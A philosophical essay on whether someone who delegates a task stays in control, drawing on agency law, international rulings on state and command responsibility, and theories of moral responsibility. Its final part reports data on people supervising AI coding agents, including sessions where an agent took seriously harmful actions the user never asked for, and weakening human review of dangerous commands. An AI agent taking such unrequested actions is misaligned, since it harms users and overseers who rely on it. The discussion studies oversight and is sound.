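In the early 1980s the United States financed, trained, armed and supplied the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. Nicaragua sued at the International Court of Justice. In its 1986 judgment, the court found that at one time the contras could not have carried out their most significant operations without American support, but it refused to attribute their abuses of civilians to the United States. Even a decisive American part in choosing the contras' targets and planning their campaign would not have been enough. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the contras committed the abuses, because they could well have committed them without that control.

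The court still held the United States responsible for its own conduct, which included arming the contras and distributing a manual that encouraged some of the abuses. It distinguished what the United States did to influence the contras from what the contras then did. Suppose the owner pays for her builder's van and helps plan his working week, and his crew burgle the house next door. By analogy, she is responsible for paying for the van, but she is responsible for the burglary only if she directed it.

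This test is stricter than the physical condition because the principal would have to direct the operation to some degree, not just be able to stop it. Frankfurt's coasting driver would probably fail it.

The appeal judges of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) took a different view in 1999, in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. They had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb army was fighting on behalf of the Yugoslav government in Belgrade, because this affected which rules of war protected Tadić's victims. They held that overall control of an organised armed group is enough. The state must do more than finance and equip the group, for example by helping to plan its military activity, but it need not give instructions for particular acts.

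The judges reasoned that an organised group has a hierarchy and its members generally follow their commanders, so a state that directs the group as a whole doesn't have to direct each soldier. For individuals outside such a group, they still required specific instructions or public approval afterwards. The rule for groups is about as close as any court has come to the influence argument, since general direction can count as control of the group without direction of the particular operation. But Belgrade was still paying Bosnian Serb officers and sharing military structures with them, so its influence wasn't only in the past. The judges also wanted more proof of control when the fighting took place outside the controlling state's territory, though less might be enough if that state was a neighbour trying to expand.

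In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. The International Court of Justice's *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007) holds that this was genocide but was not attributable to Serbia. The court applied its 1986 test, which requires effective control of each operation in which the violations occurred. It thought overall control might be a suitable test for deciding whether a conflict was international, but found that using it to decide state responsibility stretched the connection between a state and the wrongdoing almost to breaking point. The evidence did not show that Belgrade had directed the massacre, and the Bosnian Serb leaders had kept some real independence.

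The court nevertheless found that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide. This duty depends on a state's capacity to influence the people likely to commit genocide, which is affected by geographical distance and by political and other links. A state must use whatever means it reasonably has, even if it can't show that they would have succeeded. The duty begins when the state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. The government in Belgrade had more influence over the Bosnian Serbs than any other government and could hardly have been unaware of the danger, yet the court could identify nothing it had done to prevent the killing.

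The judgment therefore distinguishes fairly directly between influence at a distance and control. It contrasts people over whom a state has "a certain influence" with people under "such firm control" that their acts count as the state's own. Influence can give the state a duty to try to prevent what those people do, but it does not make their acts the state's own. The court also refused financial compensation because it could not conclude with enough certainty that Serbia's efforts would have prevented the genocide. A person may therefore have a duty to use her influence even when its effect is too uncertain for anyone to say that the outcome was up to her.

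### General Yamashita's broken communications

General Tomoyuki Yamashita took command of Japan's forces in the Philippines in October 1944, eleven days before American troops landed on Leyte. Over the next few months, soldiers nominally under his command tortured and killed prisoners and many thousands of civilians, including in Manila. By then he was in the mountains of northern Luzon, and the American advance had damaged his communications and scattered his units. He argued in his defence that he had neither ordered the crimes nor known of them, and could not have controlled the men who committed them.

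An American military commission tried Yamashita after the surrender for failing in his duty to control his troops, "permitting them to commit" the atrocities. The commission said it would be absurd to treat a commander as a murderer because one soldier committed murder, but held that he could be responsible if crimes were widespread and he made no effective attempt to discover and control them. It thought the atrocities were too extensive and organised to excuse Yamashita. It sentenced him to death on 7 December 1945, according to the International Crimes Database's *Yamashita v. Styer*.

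The U.S. Supreme Court rejected Yamashita's petition by six votes to two. Chief Justice Stone wrote that a commander must take whatever measures are within his power and appropriate in the circumstances to protect prisoners and civilians. But the extracts in the ICRC's *United States, In re Yamashita* show that the majority held only that the charge described a violation of the law of war and that the commission could find him guilty on the facts it had found. They did not weigh the evidence or decide for themselves whether he could have restrained anyone.

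Justice Frank Murphy thought this was the central issue. Nobody had alleged that Yamashita took part in the atrocities, ordered them or even knew of them. In Murphy's restatement of the charge, the victors told the general that they had done everything possible to "destroy and disorganize" his lines of communication and his control over his men, that they had succeeded, and that they now condemned him for failing to keep control efficiently. The army hanged Yamashita on 23 February 1946, less than three weeks after the decision.

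The charge against Yamashita, that he failed to control his troops, suggests that a distant and uninformed commander is not in control, although people sometimes cite the case to show the opposite. A commander who fails to control his troops may have control and not exercise it, or may have lost it. Justice Murphy argued that the Americans had taken Yamashita's control away. If Murphy was right about the facts, the commission punished Yamashita for not having control.

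Yamashita had been in command for only eleven days before the landing, and he inherited most of his officers and their habits from his predecessors. The commission heard about these difficulties and convicted him anyway. A defender of the influence view might say that he should have trained and instructed his men well enough for them to behave properly without him, but that demand would be fair only if he had commanded them for years.

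### The material ability to prevent or punish

Later tribunals asked more precisely what a superior could do. The Čelebići case concerned a camp in central Bosnia where Bosnian Muslim and Bosnian Croat forces held and abused Bosnian Serb detainees in 1992. In 1998 the ICTY acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who had coordinated forces in the area and later commanded a tactical group there, because he did not have enough command and control over the camp and its guards. It convicted Zdravko Mucić, who ran the camp, although no formal record of his appointment existed for much of the period.

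The prosecution appealed against Delalić's acquittal, arguing that substantial influence over the people who committed the crimes was enough. The appeal judges rejected this in 2001. *Effective control v. substantial influence*, from the IRMCT (which took over the tribunal's remaining work), reproduces their ruling that a superior needs effective control, meaning the material ability to prevent subordinates' offences or punish the offenders. They found that liability based on substantial influence short of this lacked "sufficient support in State practice and judicial decisions". The judges therefore rejected much the same claim as premise 2, at least for criminal law. Their reason concerned precedent, and they did not argue that influence could never be control in any sense.

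The test concerns what a superior can do in practice, so a right to control is only a starting point, unlike in agency law. A ruling in the IRMCT's *Superior responsibility* holds that formal authority gives a reasonable initial basis for assuming effective control, but the prosecution must still prove that control beyond reasonable doubt. In 2015, in a passage from the IRMCT's *Indicators of effective control*, appeal judges added that assessing material ability means considering every factor that might impede the superior. Someone in Yamashita's position could have cited broken radios as one such factor.

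The words "or punish" make the test looser than the physical condition. A superior who could not have stopped a killing may still have effective control if he could have arrested the killer the next day. The owner has a small power of the same sort, because she can refuse the last payment in week seven, but that doesn't help her change the work in week three. Courts have good reason to count the power to punish, because soldiers who expect punishment are less likely to commit the next crime.

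The judges treated knowledge as a separate requirement. ICLS's *Superior Responsibility* (2024), a training guide for lawyers, lists the relationship between superior and subordinate, the superior's knowledge, and his failure to prevent or punish as distinct elements. The Čelebići appeal judges held that a superior has "reason to know" only if he has information that puts him on notice. The information needn't be specific. A report that some of his soldiers were violent, or had been drinking before a mission, might be enough. But the judges refused to convict a superior merely for neglecting to find things out.

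This arrangement is awkward for premise 6 of the intervention argument. A superior who could restrain his men but has heard nothing about their crimes may have effective control of them, and his ignorance helps him only on the next element. On this approach, Phone only would be a case of control without knowledge. Supporters of the intervention view can reply that ignorance itself impedes a superior, especially if he has no way of finding out. That seems right for someone as isolated as the silent owner, but it is less convincing for a superior who could learn the facts by calling the camp.

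### Bemba, the remote commander

Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes a military commander responsible for crimes by forces under his effective command and control, or effective authority and control, if three conditions are met. The crimes must result from his failure to control those forces properly. He must have known, or should have known given the circumstances at the time, that the forces were committing or about to commit the crimes. He must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent or repress the crimes, or to submit the matter to the competent authorities.

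The standard of knowledge is higher for superiors who are not military commanders. They are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them, and only if the crimes concerned activities within their effective responsibility and control. For both kinds of superior, the drafters assumed that someone can have control and fail to exercise it. This is close to Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between control and controlling, although here the control consists of something the superior could have done.

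Jean-Pierre Bemba's case tested these rules on a commander in one country whose troops were in another. Bemba led the Movement for the Liberation of Congo, a rebel group with its own army in the north of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In October 2002 he sent about 1,500 of its soldiers to the Central African Republic, where President Ange-Félix Patassé was facing a rebellion. Before they left in March 2003, the soldiers murdered and raped civilians and looted their homes. Bemba visited them but spent most of the deployment at his headquarters in Congo.

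The Trial Chamber found that he could contact his commander in the field directly by radio and satellite phone, that he received intelligence reports, and that he knew of press reports about the crimes. It also found that he could discipline the soldiers and bring them home. On those findings, he was closer to full contact than to no contact, although it was difficult for him to investigate crimes in a foreign country.

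Bemba also set up an inquiry, warned the soldiers in a speech, had seven of them tried over looting, and wrote to a United Nations representative. The Trial Chamber considered these measures grossly inadequate. The inquiry had not properly pursued reports of rape and murder, and the judges thought Bemba had acted mainly to protect his movement's reputation. They listed other things he could have done, including investigating the crimes properly, removing commanders, and moving the troops away from civilians. According to de Beer's *All Necessary and Reasonable Measures*, they convicted him unanimously of war crimes and crimes against humanity in March 2016. He was sentenced to 18 years, according to the International Criminal Court's *Summary of the Appeal Judgment* (2018).

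In June 2018 the appeal judges acquitted Bemba by three votes to two, which Sadat (2019), in *Prosecutor v. Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo*, calls a surprising turn. The majority in the International Criminal Court's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* (2018) hold that the trial judges made serious errors about the measures he should have taken. In their view, the trial judges did not fully appreciate the limits on a "remote commander" who sends troops to a foreign country and then has to investigate crimes there, and did not deal properly with evidence that he wrote to that country's authorities about the allegations.

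The majority also held that a commander does not have to take every conceivable measure. He may weigh costs and benefits, and a court must say what he should have done in the actual circumstances, not what was possible in theory. Mixed motives do not make his measures inadequate. Bemba also did not receive proper notice that the prosecution would blame him for failing to redeploy his troops.

A passage extracted in *Commanders' duty and the administration of justice* (2018) bears directly on a principal who hires a surveyor. The majority say that a commander's measures are not at fault merely because others carried them out imperfectly. If he sets up an independent inquiry to which he does not belong, he must leave it free to do its work. This is sensible, since an inquiry he steers would be a weaker check on him. But it also means a commander may discharge his duty through people whose findings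 he does not control and who may find little.

Judges Monageng and Hofmański dissented and would have upheld the conviction. They thought the majority had given too little weight to the trial judges' findings of fact, which showed that Bemba could have done far more despite the distance. They also saw no error in the finding that he had known about the crimes. The majority acquitted him on the question of measures, so it did not need to rule on whether he had known about the crimes or had effective control. The judgment therefore concerns what someone at that distance could reasonably do, and does not show that Bemba lacked control because he was remote.

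Critics doubt even this. Amnesty International's *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* points out that the trial judges had treated the commander's location as a key consideration. The ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* includes the complaint that the majority expected too little of commanders. Amnesty International's *Making sense of command responsibility* argues that the majority would have had a stronger case if it had relied on the trial judges' use of hypothetical measures.

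The appeal to remoteness has a further difficulty. Bemba chose to send troops over a border, and could have foreseen that he would find it hard to investigate them there. He might have asked Patassé to agree in advance that Congolese investigators could question witnesses, or attached military police to the force. If earlier influence can help preserve control, a commander who neglects it before a foreseeable separation has less excuse for being unable to act later. But the more his guilt rests on what he should have arranged beforehand, the less we can infer from it about what he controlled during the campaign.

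### What the tests require

The tests combine ability and knowledge in different ways.

| Test | Ability to intervene | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Agency under the Restatement | A right to instruct and dismiss, which may be unusable for a time | Not required |
| Ratification after the event | Not required | Knowledge of the act, or enough information to prompt an inquiry |
| Effective control by a state (1986 and 2007) | Actual direction of the operation; ability alone is not enough | No separate requirement |
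| Overall control by a state (Tadić) | General direction of the group; no need to direct particular acts | No separate requirement |
| A state's duty to prevent genocide | Capacity to influence, even if it might not succeed | Knew, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk |
| Yamashita's conviction | Disputed | No clear finding of actual knowledge |
| Superior responsibility (Čelebići) | Material ability to prevent or punish | Knew, or had information that put him on notice |
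| Article 28, military commanders | Effective control, and measures within the commander's power | Knew or should have known |

Neither argument about delegation does well in every row. Command responsibility comes closest to requiring both conditions, but its knowledge requirement probably has more to do with guilt than with control, because courts are rightly reluctant to imprison people for crimes they had no reason to suspect. The criminal lawyer Meloni (2007) discusses whether a commander is guilty of his troops' crimes or of a separate offence of failing to act. If the offence is separate, a conviction means that he failed to do something he could have done, but he may never have controlled the crime itself. An acquittal is even weaker evidence about control, because the prosecution may have failed to prove its case.

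Agency law, which makes the fewest demands on the principal, has a different purpose. Dalley, in *A Theory of Agency Law*, argues that people who choose to act through others for their own benefit should also bear the costs. On this view, the silent owner has to pay for cabinets she no longer wants because she picked the builder and the cabinet maker did nothing wrong. The rule would be a good one even if she had lost all control of the builder. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency, advises asking which legal consequence is at stake when deciding whether someone is an agent, so the same builder might be her agent for one purpose and not for another.

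The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly when it accepted that the overall control test might suit one legal question and not another. The courts' relative rank does not determine which of the two tests better shows whether the owner is really in control.

Judges also have to consider how people will respond to their rulings. Amnesty International fears that special treatment for remote commanders will help them avoid their duties, for example by staying away from the fighting. That is a strong reason to hold a commander responsible for what he could have arranged before he left, and it would be just as strong if he had no control over his troops once he was out of reach.

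## Whether continued responsibility shows continued control

When a delegated task goes wrong, people seldom excuse the principal because she was away. Suppose the owner comes home to a flooded kitchen, and she knew her builder was careless when she hired him. Her neighbours will say the flood is partly her fault. Someone who thinks she was in control all along may take this as proof, arguing that people aren't to blame for what is beyond their control, so the flood can't have been beyond hers.

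Many philosophers accept the premise. Van de Poel and Sand endorse a version of it, that people are blameworthy only for things within their control. But the premise doesn't specify what kind of control blame requires or when a person must have it. The argument works only if blaming the owner requires that she had control of the builder's work in week three.

### The driving lesson

Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, distinguishes two kinds of control that usually go together. A driver who steers his car to the right has guidance control of it. If he could have steered it to the left instead, he also has regulative control. To separate the two, Fischer imagines a driving-school car with dual controls. The learner turns right because he wants to, and the instructor doesn't have to intervene. If the learner had shown any inclination to go another way, the instructor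 would have made the car turn right.

The learner steers just as he would in an ordinary car, so he has guidance control, although he could not have made the car go anywhere else. Fischer thinks moral responsibility requires only this kind of control. If the turn takes the car across somebody's flower bed, the learner is to blame, even though the instructor would have steered the car across it if the learner had not.

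On the full definition, a person has guidance control of an action if it comes from a mechanism that is his own and is moderately responsive to reasons. The mechanism is whatever produces the action, such as ordinary deliberation. We test its responsiveness by keeping the mechanism the same and varying the reasons. In at least one possible case, he must have a reason to do something else and do it for that reason. He must also recognise reasons in a minimally coherent pattern. We leave the instructor out of the test, since he plays no part in what actually happens.

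Premise 5 of the intervention argument is consistent with the driving lesson, in which the learner controls the car even though he can't choose a different course. The premise requires only that a principal be able to change the course of a task *when it departs from her aims*. If the car drifts to the left, the learner can bring it back, because he wants to go right and the wheel works in that direction. He is only unable to pursue a different aim, so the lesson counts against the view that control requires a choice of destinations.

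It also helps little with the case of the silent owner. The learner steers throughout the turn, whereas the owner does nothing to the kitchen in week three. If she has guidance control, it must be over the consequences of what she did before she left.

### Consequences that pass through other people

For consequences, Fischer also requires the result to be sensitive to what the person did, meaning that it would have been different if she had moved her body differently and the same type of process had followed. The test leaves out "triggering events", which did not happen but would have led to the same result by another route. For example, the owner's sister might have ordered a window in the east wall if the owner hadn't. We ignore the sister and ask whether a different plan from the owner would have put the window somewhere else.

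The owner has guidance control over where the window is, because she had reasons for the plan she drew and her builder follows plans. Guidance control doesn't require her to be able to reach him afterwards, so she has it just as fully without contact as with it.

This result depends on how we describe the process. Fischer says we should hold other people's behaviour fixed when we test for sensitivity. If we held the builder's behaviour fixed, he would knock through the east wall whatever the plan said, so we have to count his following the plan as part of the process. That seems reasonable, but Fischer admits he has no explicit theory of what makes two processes the same type, and delegation produces many hard cases. For example, a builder who puts a nail through a water pipe is carrying out the owner's plan, but his carelessness has nothing to do with the plan.

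The flood passes the test in any case, because it would not have happened if she had never hired him. Taken alone, the condition would therefore give a principal guidance control over nearly everything that would not have happened without the delegation. In their 1998 book, Fischer and Mark Ravizza also require foresight in some cases. Van de Poel and Sand explain that when the consequence includes the way it came about, such as "the builder she hired flooded the kitchen", it must be reasonable to expect her to believe that this will or may result from what she does.

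In another respect, the condition may be too strict. In an example that van de Poel and Sand discuss, three people who are unaware of one another each pour some of a substance into a lake, and any two of the amounts are enough to poison it. None of them would have saved the lake by not pouring, yet all three seem equally responsible. Van de Poel and Sand suggest requiring only that the person's action make a difference in some possible scenario. Principals can be in a similar position. If seven board members vote unanimously, by secret ballot, to hire a crooked contractor, each may be to blame, although no single member could have prevented the hiring even on the day of the vote.

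Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, argues that blame can pass through another person even where nobody has delegated anything. Stringer wants Mouzone dead. In one version of the case he shoots him, with a 0.8 chance of killing him. In the other, he tells Omar, truthfully, that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved. Stringer knows there is again a 0.8 chance that Mouzone will die, this time because Omar decides to take revenge. Omar freely decides to kill Mouzone and does. Blomberg thinks Stringer is fully to blame for the killing in both versions, because he intended it and it happened roughly as he foresaw. Omar is fully to blame too. (The law is more lenient, and Blomberg knows of no legal system that would hold Stringer liable for what Omar did.)

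After the conversation, Stringer may have no idea where Omar is and no way to call him off. It would be strange to say Stringer is in control of Omar's search for Mouzone, yet he is as much to blame as if he had used a gun himself. Even with a gun, he would have no control over what happened immediately after he pulled the trigger.

Some philosophers object that a person is responsible only for what his intentions cause *robustly*, meaning it would still have happened in somewhat different circumstances. Omar, for example, might have noticed a police car outside Mouzone's house and gone home. If these philosophers are right, blame would be evidence of something like the reliable success by which Shepherd measures control. Blomberg replies with an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Diana, a supremely intelligent being, assembles a zygote so that the man it becomes will do a particular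 thing thirty years later. Small changes in the world would have ruined her plan, but she knows there won't be any. If that thing is a murder, she seems to be to blame for it, although her rate of success across varied circumstances would be close to zero.

Blomberg also points out that agreements and hierarchies normally make the causal connection robust. An owner with a contract therefore has a more robust influence on her builder's actions than Stringer has on Omar's. But we learn this from the contract and how reliably the builder keeps to it, and we would know it even if nothing had gone wrong and nobody were to blame.

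### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

In *The Truth about Tracing*, Fischer and Tognazzini (2009) describe Dan, who gets drunk at a party, drives home and runs over a pedestrian. By then his reflexes are so poor that he lacks the control that responsibility requires. He is still responsible, because he had control over whether to get drunk. Philosophers call this tracing. It requires that, at the earlier time, Dan had control over what he did and was in a position to know where it might lead.

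Tracing is a serious problem for the argument from blame to control. Philosophers appeal to it because the person lacked control when the harm occurred. If we infer that Dan must have been in control of the car because he is to blame for the accident, we misunderstand why he is to blame.

According to Flummer's *In Defense of Tracing* (2016), Matt King argues that tracing is unnecessary because recklessness or negligence can fully explain a person's responsibility in these cases. On King's view, we can blame Dan for drinking when he knew he might drive, without carrying his responsibility forward to the accident. Flummer defends tracing against this argument. On either view, Dan's blame depends on what he did at the party and does not require him to have had any control at the wheel.

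A more troubling objection comes from Manuel Vargas, whose best-known example is Jeff the Jerk. At fifteen, Jeff notices that the boys who do well with girls are rude and inconsiderate, so he trains himself to be like them. It works, and he stays that way. Many years later, as a middle manager, he has to lay off some long-standing employees, and he does it despicably. We may want to say that he is responsible, and that by now he can't help being like this. But at fifteen he couldn't have foreseen that he would one day lay people off. If that is right, there is no earlier time at which he had both the control and the knowledge that tracing requires. Vargas concludes that we must revise or abandon either tracing or the knowledge requirement, or accept that people are responsible less often than we think.

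Fischer and Tognazzini doubt that Jeff lacks control, since we usually assume even very rude people could restrain themselves. Their main reply is that he only had to foresee the outcome in broad terms. A fifteen-year-old can't foresee that he will fire particular people on a particular afternoon, but he can foresee that someone who becomes a jerk will treat people badly.

This seems right, though with delegation much depends on how broadly the foreseen outcome may be described. If "something may go wrong" were specific enough, every principal would have foreseen every mishap. But almost nobody who hires a builder can foresee that he will put a nail through the pipe behind the sink on the tenth day. The useful description is somewhere in between, such as "he will do careless damage". An owner can foresee this of a builder with a bad record, but hardly of one who has already built her five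 good kitchens.

Tracing can also lead back to something a person failed to do. Fischer and Tognazzini discuss a woman who forgets a close friend's birthday. She didn't choose to forget, but she could have put the date in her calendar. They think she would not be responsible if she had taken every reasonable precaution and still forgotten. Similarly, the owner may be to blame because she never arranged for a surveyor, even if the builder had seemed sound. That omission was under her control until she left.

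### Porter on delegating to a machine

Porter's thesis, *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (2021), extends tracing to delegation. In one example, Jacinta is riding in her self-driving car when a child runs out from behind some parked cars. The striped shadows of the trees delay the car's sensors. The car alerts Jacinta to take over, but too late for her to do so, and it hits the child. Arguably, nobody was negligent.

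Some philosophers would say that such cases leave a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is responsible because nobody had enough control or knowledge. Calderonio has a similar worry about the car plant that can't stop once someone has pressed the button. If the robots redesign the car and the result is harmful, it may be too much to put all the responsibility on the person who pressed the button, who could neither foresee nor control what the robots did. People who believe in responsibility gaps infer from the absence of control that nobody is responsible, while people who think the absent owner must be in control infer her control from her blame. Both groups assume that responsibility for a harm requires control of the process that immediately causes it.

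Porter rejects that assumption. Under the "principal-proxy tracing principle", the consequences of a delegate's actions are as attributable to the principal as if she had acted personally. Three features of delegation support this: the principal instigates the task, the delegate carries it out in her place, and she authorises it to do so. Instigation alone would not be enough, since someone who organises a cricket match is not responsible if the ball knocks out a fielder. With a self-driving car, the principals include the engineers who set limits on its behaviour and the regulators who approve it, so they share responsibility with Jacinta.

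Porter builds on Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio's work on delegation but, unlike them, holds that delegating a task involves suspending control over it. A boss who tells an employee to arrange a meeting is no longer controlling how he arranges it, even though she may step in and take over. A defender of the influence view will say that the boss is still in control and has only stopped exercising it. That may be true of her, but it is harder to say of Jacinta, who could not have intervened in time. The car also wasn't responding to her reasons or the engineers' when it failed to detect the child. Porter still attributes the injury to Jacinta and the engineers because of their part in the decision to delegate.

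This attribution is weaker than blame. It means the principal is open to moral appraisal and must be able to justify what they did, so Porter can apply it to harms that nobody foresaw. A principal escapes blame only if they were not negligent, the risk assessment took account of moral values such as fairness, and the purpose of the delegation justifies the risk to other people. If Jacinta was only showing off a new toy, she is partly to blame for the child's injury. She may not be if she chose the car because it was safer or polluted less.

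The third requirement clearly separates blame from control, though it is demanding and many people will think it too harsh on someone who was only going shopping. Jacinta could make two trips to the supermarket and be to blame after only one of them, even if what the car did, what she knew and what she could have done about it were the same both times, because her reasons for delegating were different.

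### Responsibility that comes before control

A person can be responsible for something without being to blame for it. Van de Poel and Sand imagine someone who suddenly slaps the person she is talking to. He may fairly demand an explanation, even if she had a seizure and is not to blame. If he is hurt, she should also help him, perhaps by calling a doctor. She may therefore have to account for what happened and put it right, although she never had control over it. Likewise, an owner who pays to repair the ceiling of the flat below doesn't thereby admit that she controlled the plumbing.

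Responsibility can also concern future outcomes. The director of a public transport company is responsible for getting passengers safely to their destinations. Van de Poel and Sand hold that others can properly assign her this responsibility only if she can do the checking and correcting that Goodin describes, for example by having someone inspect the vehicles. This kind of responsibility does imply present control. But we can't use it to show that the silent owner has control in week three, because we would first have to establish that she can monitor the builder and intervene, and she can do neither.

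People can *take* responsibility under weaker conditions than those for being held responsible. In another of van de Poel and Sand's examples, a woman is upset about dangerous traffic in her neighbourhood. She has no power to lower the speed limit or install traffic lights, so it would be unreasonable for others to hold her responsible for making the roads safe. She may still take that responsibility if she reasonably believes that she can acquire the control she needs, for example by organising her neighbours or getting elected to the city council. She then has the responsibility before she has the control, and is obliged to extend her control to meet it.

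Sometimes taking such responsibility is a duty. Van de Poel and Sand think this depends on how serious and urgent the problem is, whether the person is especially able to deal with it, and how she is connected with it, including whether she is already to blame. Suppose the owner is two days' walk from the nearest telephone when another traveller tells her that her builder lost his last job for leaving the gas on. She hired him and can dismiss him, and someone could get hurt, so she probably ought to start walking. She has to go because she is responsible for what happens in her house and can't yet do anything about it.

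### What blame is evidence of

Blame can still be good evidence of the control the owner had on the morning she left. If we are sure that she is to blame for the flood because of the builder she chose, we can infer that the choice was hers to make and that she had some warning of what he was like. She controlled the decision to delegate. The political leader who approved the drones had that kind of control too, and it may be enough to explain her responsibility after she can no longer shut them down. It may also explain why a researcher answers for her AI agent's mistakes no matter how good her written agenda was, and much of why people blame a commander who sent his troops where he knew he couldn't supervise them.

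An owner's continued responsibility is much weaker evidence of control in the weeks after hiring a builder than of control over the hiring itself. Imagine two owners who hire the same careless builder. The first has no contact with him during the work. The second has a working phone and receives daily photographs, but doesn't bother with either. The builder floods both kitchens, and both owners are to blame for hiring him. The second is also to blame for not intervening, because a photograph on the tenth day showed water on the floor and she could have rung him that evening. But we have to know that she had the photograph and the phone before we can blame her for this, so we can't then use that blame to prove that she was in control.

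None of this shows that the silent owner lacks control. If her plan and her choice of builder reliably keep the work directed to her aims, defenders of the influence view can cite that as grounds for saying she has control, even when the kitchen turns out well and nobody is to blame.

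## What AI agents show about users who are not watching

Many people who use AI agents resemble the second owner, who had a working phone and daily photographs but used neither. They could follow the agent's work and stop it, but they are busy with something else. If the instructions and limits they set beforehand still keep the work on course, premise 2 of the influence argument looks stronger, and anyone who insists that control requires watching and stopping has to explain what these users lack.

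Much of the evidence comes from coding agents, because their makers record how people supervise them. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software for a user. Until August 2026 it usually asked permission as it worked. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that nobody reads them. Users also reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent shows them, so they evidently read some of what they are asked to approve. But a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests.

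Users give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. In data from February 2026, new users let every action go ahead without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to The Decoder. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40 per cent, Blockchain News reports, yet experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started stepping in when something looks wrong, much like Pettit's herdsman. This is a reasonable way to supervise as long as they are watching. But as with the congressional committees, we can't tell from the number of interventions whether anyone was watching the rest of the time.

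### Who catches a dangerous command

Anthropic also tested how well people use the power to refuse. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. Anthropic then tested the same commands on "auto mode", an automatic check that reviews each action and blocks those it classes as too risky. It blocked 937 (89 per cent). Anthropic's counts give the following breakdown.

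| | Automatic check blocked the command | Automatic check let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If either a tester or the check could have blocked a command, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone.

Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers were working on an artificial project with nothing of their own to lose. People may be more careful with their own files. But the testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 per cent early in the session to about 5 per cent after fifty or more earlier requests. Anthropic found a smaller difference in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent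 in auto mode. But users in the two modes may have been doing different kinds of work.

Each tester seems to have met both the physical and the epistemic condition, because they could have stopped the command by refusing it and it was shown on the screen. A defender of the intervention view can say that the testers had control and failed to exercise it, which is consistent with premise 5. The result is therefore more of a problem for anyone who recommends approval buttons as a safety measure than for the intervention view as an account of control.

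Claude Code's automatic check also gives the influence view less support than it first seems to. The check is a rule that someone set in advance, but it inspects every action while the agent is working and can block it. It does the surveyor's job, so it replaces the *user's* watching without removing the need for watching. It also relies on the user in difficult cases. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

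### What the law asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what a system can and can't do, monitor it for anomalies, override its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. When adopted in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these requirements for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and policing, and to August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products.

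These duties come close to combining the physical and epistemic conditions, and they allow the overseer less absence than the influence view does. But the law is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so it shows what European legislators thought prudent, not that someone who falls short of the standard has lost control.

The standard is also hard to meet. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked computer scientists and psychologists to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had twenty minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than fifteen seconds an answer. Many tried to check every test, which would have meant more or less doing the grading themselves, and they found this ineffective and frustrating.

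Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that laws and standards, including the AI Act, use "oversight" and "control" too loosely. They reserve "control" for operational measures meant to prevent failures before or while a system runs. Oversight either reviews what the system has already done or sets policy for it. It can detect failures, correct them, and give people reasons to avoid them in future. For example, a limit that blocks a suspicious bank payment is control, while finding a fraudulent payment the next day and reversing it is oversight. Someone whose oversight is meant to prevent a failure therefore also needs some means of control.

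In this terminology, a limit on the builder's payments is a form of control even if the owner never looks at her account. But Manheim and Homewood think limits fixed beforehand are enough without human supervision only if the designers have formally specified the relevant systems and every scenario in which the limits must apply. Engineers can do this for a fuel injector, which works too fast for anyone to supervise. If the context changes or the system's range of action is open, Manheim and Homewood think it is impossible, at least for now, to design adequate limits. A general-purpose AI agent is closer to this second case, as is a builder who may find a rotten joist.

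Their definition is a proposal for regulators, so it can't settle what being in control is. Their condition on limits bears more on premise 2 because it concerns when earlier influence can be expected to keep the work directed to the principal's aims. A rule can also depend on someone's presence without mentioning it. In one of their examples, a self-driving car pulls over and waits for instructions when something goes wrong. This is sensible if a passenger is there to notice. If the company then uses the car for deliveries with nobody inside, the car may wait at the roadside without anyone knowing it needs help.

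They say that people cannot meaningfully oversee a language model's changes to complex software in real time, because even the software's developers often don't understand what a change will do. They also warn against systems that include a person only to satisfy a formal requirement.

### Feeling responsible and feeling in control

An experiment by Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, put some people in roughly that position. The 274 participants each watched ten short videos from an autonomous delivery drone. In each one, the drone got into difficulty, a signal sounded, and the participant had seven seconds to choose what it should do. A simulated AI system left all six actions available to some participants and greyed out all but four, two or one for others. It removed only bad options in the first nine videos, but in the tenth every action led to a crash.

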